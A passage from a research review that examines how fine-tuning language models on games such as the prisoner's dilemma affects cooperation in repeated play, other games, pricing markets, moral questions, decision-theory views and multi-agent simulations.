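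Decisions made without any history poorly predicted behaviour in repeated games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player volunteers, but volunteers receive less than the other players. The aligned versions volunteered 2.7 points more often than the supervised ones in single-round decisions, but 7.3 points less often in repeated games with 40 visible rounds. The difference shifted in the same direction in all seven lineages.

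Fine-tuning can also raise a model's cooperation rate without reducing the effect of a bad history. The researchers followed one model lineage through seven training stages. A late stage, which used reinforcement learning to improve instruction following, raised cooperation at both history lengths, but lengthening the history still reduced the model's cooperation more than it reduced the base version's.

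### Setting the history and the message separately

When players can send messages, a model may respond to its partner's promises as well as its partner's past moves. In the main experiment by Lorè and colleagues, players changed their move in 18.9% of rounds after the first when they could send messages, compared with 63.8% when they couldn't. But messages also changed the later history of moves, so these games can't show how messages and history interact.

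Experiment 2 varied the partner's last move and its message independently. The researchers took 38,400 decisions from saved games with messages and rewrote the latest round. In the rewritten round, the model always played A, the cooperative move in the prisoner's dilemma, and its partner played either A or B. The researchers combined each version with one of two messages, in which the partner said it would either pursue the mutually beneficial outcome or prioritise its own highest score.

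The researchers read the probability of choosing A directly from the model's output. They then calculated expected switching, the chance that independent choices in two successive rounds would differ. If *p* is the probability of A in one round and *q* the probability in the next, expected switching is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*.

The table shows how many percentage points more switching to expect after the selfish message than after the mutual-benefit message. The last column shows the interaction, which the researchers measured as half the difference between the values for the two histories.

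| Model | Partner last played A | Partner last played B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.2 | −3.6 | 3.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | +39.8 | −0.8 | 20.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +11.9 | −24.3 | 18.1 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | +19.9 | −12.7 | 16.3 |

The effect of the message depended on the history in all four models. The selfish message made Granite's play less steady if the partner had played A, but steadier if the partner had played B. Averaging over the two histories would leave an effect of only 3.6 points and hide both responses. A test that uses only one kind of history could therefore misrepresent how a model treats promises.

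Expected switching doesn't measure cooperation, however. A player that cooperates with 95% probability every round has the same expected switching rate, 9.5%, as one that cooperates with 5% probability. Because the researchers recorded the probability of A for every version, they could also report p_CC and p_CD for the prisoner's dilemma under each message. To find p_DC and p_DD, they would need more versions in which the model's own last move was B. Running those versions without messages would also show whether Qwen's constant alternation is a response to its own last move.

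## Transfer to other games and open-ended tasks

The tests so far mostly changed the wording, the partner or the history and kept the game the same. Changing the game shows whether a model learned anything it can use elsewhere. A good result means more the further the new task is from the training game, and it helps to distinguish three distances:

- Another payoff table in the same format. Only the numbers change, and the model can still answer with one of two words. The four matrix games that Tennant and colleagues added are at this distance.
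- A game with more players or richer actions. The model may have to choose a price or a quantity, so no single word stands for cooperating.
- A task in ordinary language with no stated payoffs. The model has to work out who gains and who loses before it can tell which choice is cooperative.

Adding players gives each one more moves to keep track of, and it can also change how much each can take and whom retaliation harms. Suppose five people fish in a lake that holds 100 tonnes, and the fish they leave double by the next season, up to 100 tonnes again. They can take 10 tonnes each every season without running out, but ten people could take only 5 each. In the group of five, someone who overfishes in response to one greedy neighbour also harms the other three.

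Results from single-player tasks suggest that transfer depends heavily on how similar the new task is to the training task. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen models in one text environment at a time. The five environments included a web shop, a household and a grid world. Scores in the training environment rose by an average of 51 percentage points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger one, but scores in the other four rose by only about 3 points for both. Training the larger model in the grid world lowered its web shop score from 29% to 10%. However, training it on only the easier web shop tasks raised its score on the harder ones by 60 points.

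### Why the right answer has to change

If cooperating is the right answer in every test game, a model that always cooperates will pass. This is why Defective Coordination was the most useful of Tennant and colleagues' new games. The same problem limits Liu and colleagues' results from training on forward-looking reasoning.

Changing the multiplier in a public goods game can fix this. Suppose three players each keep one point or contribute it to a pot, which the game multiplies and shares equally. With a multiplier of 1.5, each point contributed gives every player 0.5 points, so the contributor loses 0.5 points but the group's total rises by 0.5. With a multiplier of 0.6, each point contributed gives every player 0.2 points and the total falls by 0.4, so everyone is better off if nobody contributes. The table gives the next move under four rules. "Reciprocate for mutual gain" means contributing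 only if the multiplier is above 1 and the other players contributed last time.

| Rule | Pot grows, others paid | Pot grows, others kept | Pot shrinks, others paid | Pot shrinks, others kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | Pay | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Raise the group's total | Pay | Pay | Keep | Keep |
| Copy the others | Pay | Keep | Pay | Keep |
| Reciprocate for mutual gain | Pay | Keep | Keep | Keep |

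All four rules lead to the same move when the pot grows and the other players contributed, and self-play between cooperative models keeps producing this situation. The two middle columns are enough to tell the four rules apart.

### From the prisoner's dilemma to trust and bargaining

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on a sequential prisoner's dilemma, where one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. In the training examples, the model had to state its choice for three positions at once: moving first, moving second after cooperation, and moving second after defection.

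The self-interested version learned to maximise its own expected points. The moral version learned a rule based on Kant's idea that you should act only in ways you could want everyone to act:

value = 0.5 × (own expected points against typical people) + 0.5 × (own expected points if the other player used the same strategy).

A program calculated the best answer under each rule, so no human labelling was needed. It set the other player's cooperation rates to those of people in an earlier experiment: 33% when moving first, 28% when responding to cooperation and 11% when responding to defection. In one example, mutual cooperation pays 81 points each and mutual defection 38, while a lone defector gets 90 and the cooperator 34. A self-interested second mover always defects, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. A self-interested first mover expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 points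 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting, so it cooperates.

Each version trained on 400 such examples, each with different payoffs and the calculation written out. For 80% of them, the researchers chose payoffs where other motives, such as altruism or a dislike of inequality, would have led to a different answer.

They then tested both versions on the training game and two others, using six sets of payoffs per game and 50 sessions per set. In the trust game, an investor can hand money to a trustee, who either returns a share or keeps everything. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers an equal or unequal split, and if the responder rejects it, both get very little. The table shows how often each version made each choice and what a purely self-interested player would do.

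| Choice | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version | Pure self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate first | 97% | 100% | 98% | Depends on beliefs |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after cooperation | 98% | 0% | 89% | Never |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after defection | 2% | 0% | 6% | Never |
| Trust: return a share | 95% | 55% | 88% | Never |
| Ultimatum: offer an equal split | 96% | 100% | 100% | Depends on beliefs |
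| Ultimatum: accept an unequal split | 92% | 56% | 49% | Always |

GPT-4o reciprocated almost perfectly in the sequential game before any training. Its cooperation rate was 96 percentage points higher when the other player had cooperated than when it had defected, compared with 83 points for the moral version. The training therefore didn't create the moral version's reciprocity.

The self-interested version cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second for all six sets of payoffs in its training game. Given its stated beliefs about the other player, cooperating first sometimes had a lower expected payoff than defecting. With payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, for example, cooperating first would earn it about 27 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too many examples in which cooperating first was best.

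The moral version did respond to those payoffs. It cooperated in response to cooperation only 32% of the time, compared with 100% for the other five payoff sets. This change is in the right direction under the moral rule, because if everybody cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, each player would average (90 + 10)/2 = 50 points, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation.

Results in the two new games were worse. A trustee faces the same choice as a second mover whose partner has just cooperated, so the self-interested version should have kept everything. Instead, it returned a share 55% of the time, and more often when keeping everything earned 90 points (77%) than when it earned 80 (33%).

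The ultimatum game is the more useful test because the right answer changes. Under both rules, a responder should always accept an unequal split, since rejecting it leaves 10 points and even the worst offer is worth 15. The original model accepted 92% of the time, and both kinds of training cut this to about half. Both trained versions had learned to defect after a defection, and they may have treated an unequal offer as a defection. The test also limited answers to 20 characters, which left no room for the calculations the models had practised in training.

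Lu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned versions largely behave as their rules predict. The results support this in the training game, at least for second movers, but much less in the other two games.

### Setting prices and sharing resources

Lu and colleagues also had the models run two competing firms that could set any price. Two firms that each maximise their own profit in a single round would charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.93. The prompt either stressed long-run profit or pointed out that undercutting a rival brings in more sales. For each combination, they ran the market three times for 300 rounds and averaged the prices over the last 20.

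| Pair of firms | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two original models | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two self-interested versions | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two moral versions | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Both fine-tuned versions charged less than the original model, and the moral version charged the least. However, the moral version's training rule favours a high price, because it gives half the weight to the profit a firm would make if its rival charged the same price. If both firms follow the rule in a single round, they charge about 1.71. The moral version should therefore have charged more than the single-round competitive price, but with the undercutting prompt it charged less.

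Lu and colleagues describe the low prices as consistent with Kantian morality, but that would require the rule to count the buyers' interests, and it counts only the firm's own profit. Firms that cooperate by keeping prices high harm their customers, so "cooperation" learned from two-player games does not determine which side a model should help. With only three runs per combination, the differences may also be partly due to chance.

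In a 2026 funding request on Manifund, a website where donors support research projects, a researcher named Yves wrote that transfer "hasn't worked yet" from training on single decisions in two-player games to GovSim, a simulation in which several agents share a limited resource. Yves described using reinforcement learning, with rewards based on moral principles, to train models to cooperate in social dilemmas.

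This is one person's unreviewed statement about unfinished work, and it includes no figures. The request suggests a technical reason for some of the difficulty. The standard training algorithm gives every move in a game the same credit, so a greedy move in a game that went well is reinforced as much as the generous ones. The project was due to test ways of giving each move its own credit, along with a more varied mix of games and opponents.

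### Moral dilemmas without a payoff table

In their test furthest from the games, Lu and colleagues asked the models about driverless cars, with 200 sessions per model for each of two sets of questions. In one set, a car must kill either its passenger or ten pedestrians. All three models always said that saving the pedestrians was the moral choice. Because the original GPT-4o also said this, the result can't show that anything carried over from the games.

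In the other set, the model had to imagine itself in a car with a family member or a coworker and rate, from 0 to 100, how willing it would be to buy each of two kinds of car.

| Car and companion | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the most lives, family member | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Saves the most lives, coworker | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| Protects its passengers, family member | 14 | 0 | 7 |
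| Protects its passengers, coworker | 21 | 1 | 2 |

The researchers interpret the drop from 88 to 20 as self-interest responding to higher personal stakes. But a self-interested buyer is in the car both times and should want the one that protects its passengers, whoever else is aboard. The self-interested version showed almost no interest in that car. The spread of its answers to the family question also fits a mixture of 0s and 100s, with 100 in about a fifth of sessions. Training, where every choice was 0 or 1, may simply have taught it to give extreme answers.

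The moral version was about as willing to buy the life-saving car as the original model. The gap between how it treated family and coworkers shrank from 6 points before training to about 1. This would fit a moral rule that applies to everyone equally, but so would many other changes.

Fine-tuning on game examples can also affect behaviour unrelated to either rule. Lu and colleagues found that it made GPT-4o much better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. A third version, trained on the same games with the answers shuffled, would be a useful control. If its answers about cars also changed, the rules would not be the reason.

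### From defecting against copies to views on decision theory

Training that rewards defection has had clearer effects on open-ended answers than training that rewards cooperation. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) trained Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 on single-round prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself, then asked for its views on how to make decisions in general.

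Philosophers disagree about what to do in this game. According to causal decision theory, only the effects of your choice matter. Your choice can't affect what the copy does, so you should defect. According to evidential decision theory, your choice also matters as evidence of what the copy will do. If you cooperate, the copy probably will too, so cooperating may be better.

The 32 training prompts presented the game in very different ways. In one, two market stalls choose whether to cut their prices. In another, two copies each write a haiku, and the score depends on which of them mention a river. None of the prompts included words such as "cooperate", "defect" or "decision theory", but Kimi still reliably recognised the dilemma.

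For each prompt, Kimi wrote 16 answers, and a program scored each one by the points it would earn on average against the other 15. In the simplest version, two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Suppose 90% of a large group of answers cooperate. A cooperative answer earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 points, and a defecting one earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Training reinforces answers that beat the group's average, so it pushes the model to defect, even though answers would earn more if they all cooperated than if they all defected. The researchers stopped after 70 steps, when training had converged.

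They compared Kimi's answers before and after training in several ways:

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision theory is correct? (1,000 answers) | – | 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory |
| Is it irrational to cooperate with a copy? | 0 of 20 said yes | 18 of 20 said yes |
| Does the forum LessWrong recommend irrational behaviour in this game? | 0 of 20 said yes | 0 of 20 said yes |
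| Are LessWrong users systematically overconfident? | 80 of 100 said yes | 58 of 100 said yes |

The researchers also used 130 questions about attitudes from DTBench, a set of tests on decision theory. Twenty-four answers changed from supporting only evidential decision theory to supporting only causal decision theory, and two changed the other way. Random variation would have produced similar numbers of changes in both directions. The net change was about 32% of the answers that had supported only evidential decision theory.

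Most of the 24 questions weren't about copies. Seven involved someone who predicts your choice, eight involved several parties, and three were stag hunts. A habit of picking a particular word can't explain a shift across such different questions. But only three of the 24 were abstract, and both answers that moved the other way were also abstract. The evidence for a change in Kimi's abstract views therefore comes mainly from the open question about which theory is correct.

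The last two rows of the table show that training didn't generalise to hostility towards LessWrong, an internet forum whose users mostly reject causal decision theory. After an earlier training run, Kimi dismissed the forum's users as amateurs when a question mentioned their views, but the untrained model sometimes wrote similar things. After the final run, Kimi was less likely to call them overconfident. When the researchers compared answers that supported the same theory, training had no clear effect on how positively Kimi wrote about the forum. Kimi probably wrote more negatively on average only because it supported causal decision theory more often.

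Damage to Kimi's general abilities is unlikely to explain the main result, because after training it still correctly answered just under 90% of DTBench's questions about decision-theoretic skills. However, the experiment lacks a second model trained on the same prompts with a different reward. That reward could score each answer by the points it would earn if the copy made the same choice, which would favour cooperation because mutual cooperation earns 1 point and mutual defection earns none. If Kimi then moved towards evidential decision theory, the shift would clearly be due to which choice was rewarded. Training this second model would also show whether the effects of training to cooperate spread as widely as those of training to defect.

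The experiment measured opinions, and a model's opinions may not match its behaviour. To find out whether training on games makes a model worse at working with others, researchers would have to give it a shared task and observe what it does.

### Unfamiliar company in five social settings

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 contest in which 25 teams built agents for Concordia, a simulation where characters talk and act in ordinary language. The teams wrote prompts and code around the same model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, without fine-tuning it, so the results are a baseline for what a small model can do without cooperation training.

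In the five settings, friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played games such as the prisoner's dilemma after discussing them. The teams developed their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then tested them on 14 held-out scenarios, which changed the time, place and number of players and introduced unfamiliar characters.

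They also varied who was in the majority. In "resident" scenarios, most of the players were copies of the tested agent, with a few outsiders. In "visitor" scenarios, the agent was in the minority and had to fit in with the others' conventions. Comparing the two can show whether an agent cooperates well only with copies of itself, which ordinary self-play cannot show. Some held-out scenarios contained characters who offered no good opportunity to cooperate, so always cooperating was not a safe strategy.

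The average score was 0.43, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score in a scenario) to 1 (the highest). Agents averaged nearly 0.9 in one scenario but scored below 0.5 in most. Only five agents did clearly better than a simple "rational" agent that the organisers used for comparison.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the skills they expected it to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where agents needed to persuade others, follow conventions, negotiate, coordinate or discourage antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the rational agent in their skill at persuasion. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, the weakness that matters most for reciprocity. In the records, agents also lost track of their goals and made selfish decisions.

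Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones. This suggests overfitting, even though the held-out scenarios were variations on the same five settings. Nobody had changed the model's parameters, but people can overfit a prompt to its test cases, much as training can overfit a model to its prompt.

Gemma 2 is old and small, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The design would still be suitable for testing a fine-tuned model. A researcher could keep one team's code, replace Gemma 2 with a version trained to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and compare the two models in scenarios with cooperative characters and, separately, in scenarios with uncooperative ones. If the trained version did better only with cooperative characters, it could have learned to cooperate unconditionally.

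### A direction inside the model

Another way to look for something shared between games is to intervene inside the model. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) did this with Llama-3-8B, which had no cooperation training. They found a direction in the model's internal activity, a fixed pattern of numbers that they could add or subtract in different amounts. In the prisoner's dilemma, adding more of it made the model more likely to choose "Cooperate", and subtracting it made "Defect" more likely.

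The researchers then added the same pattern in three other games. In Stag Hunt, it also changed the model's choices gradually, but towards hunting hares, the safe choice rather than the cooperative one. In Battle of the Sexes, another name for Bach or Stravinsky, only very large amounts of the pattern had an effect, and they also made the model's text incoherent. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if the choices match and the other if they differ, the pattern did not reliably control the model's choices.

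A direction for cooperation in general should have pushed the model towards hunting stags. The names of the moves also seem to matter a great deal. Three larger models cooperated in every round when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but in only 36% to 52% of rounds when the researchers called them "Circle" and "Square" and described the game neutrally. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated their search on new prompts, they found a different direction that barely affected the choice in their most precise test. Anyone who uses this method on a fine-tuned model should therefore search for the direction using several sets of names for the moves, and check that it favours the helpful move in games where helping takes a different form.
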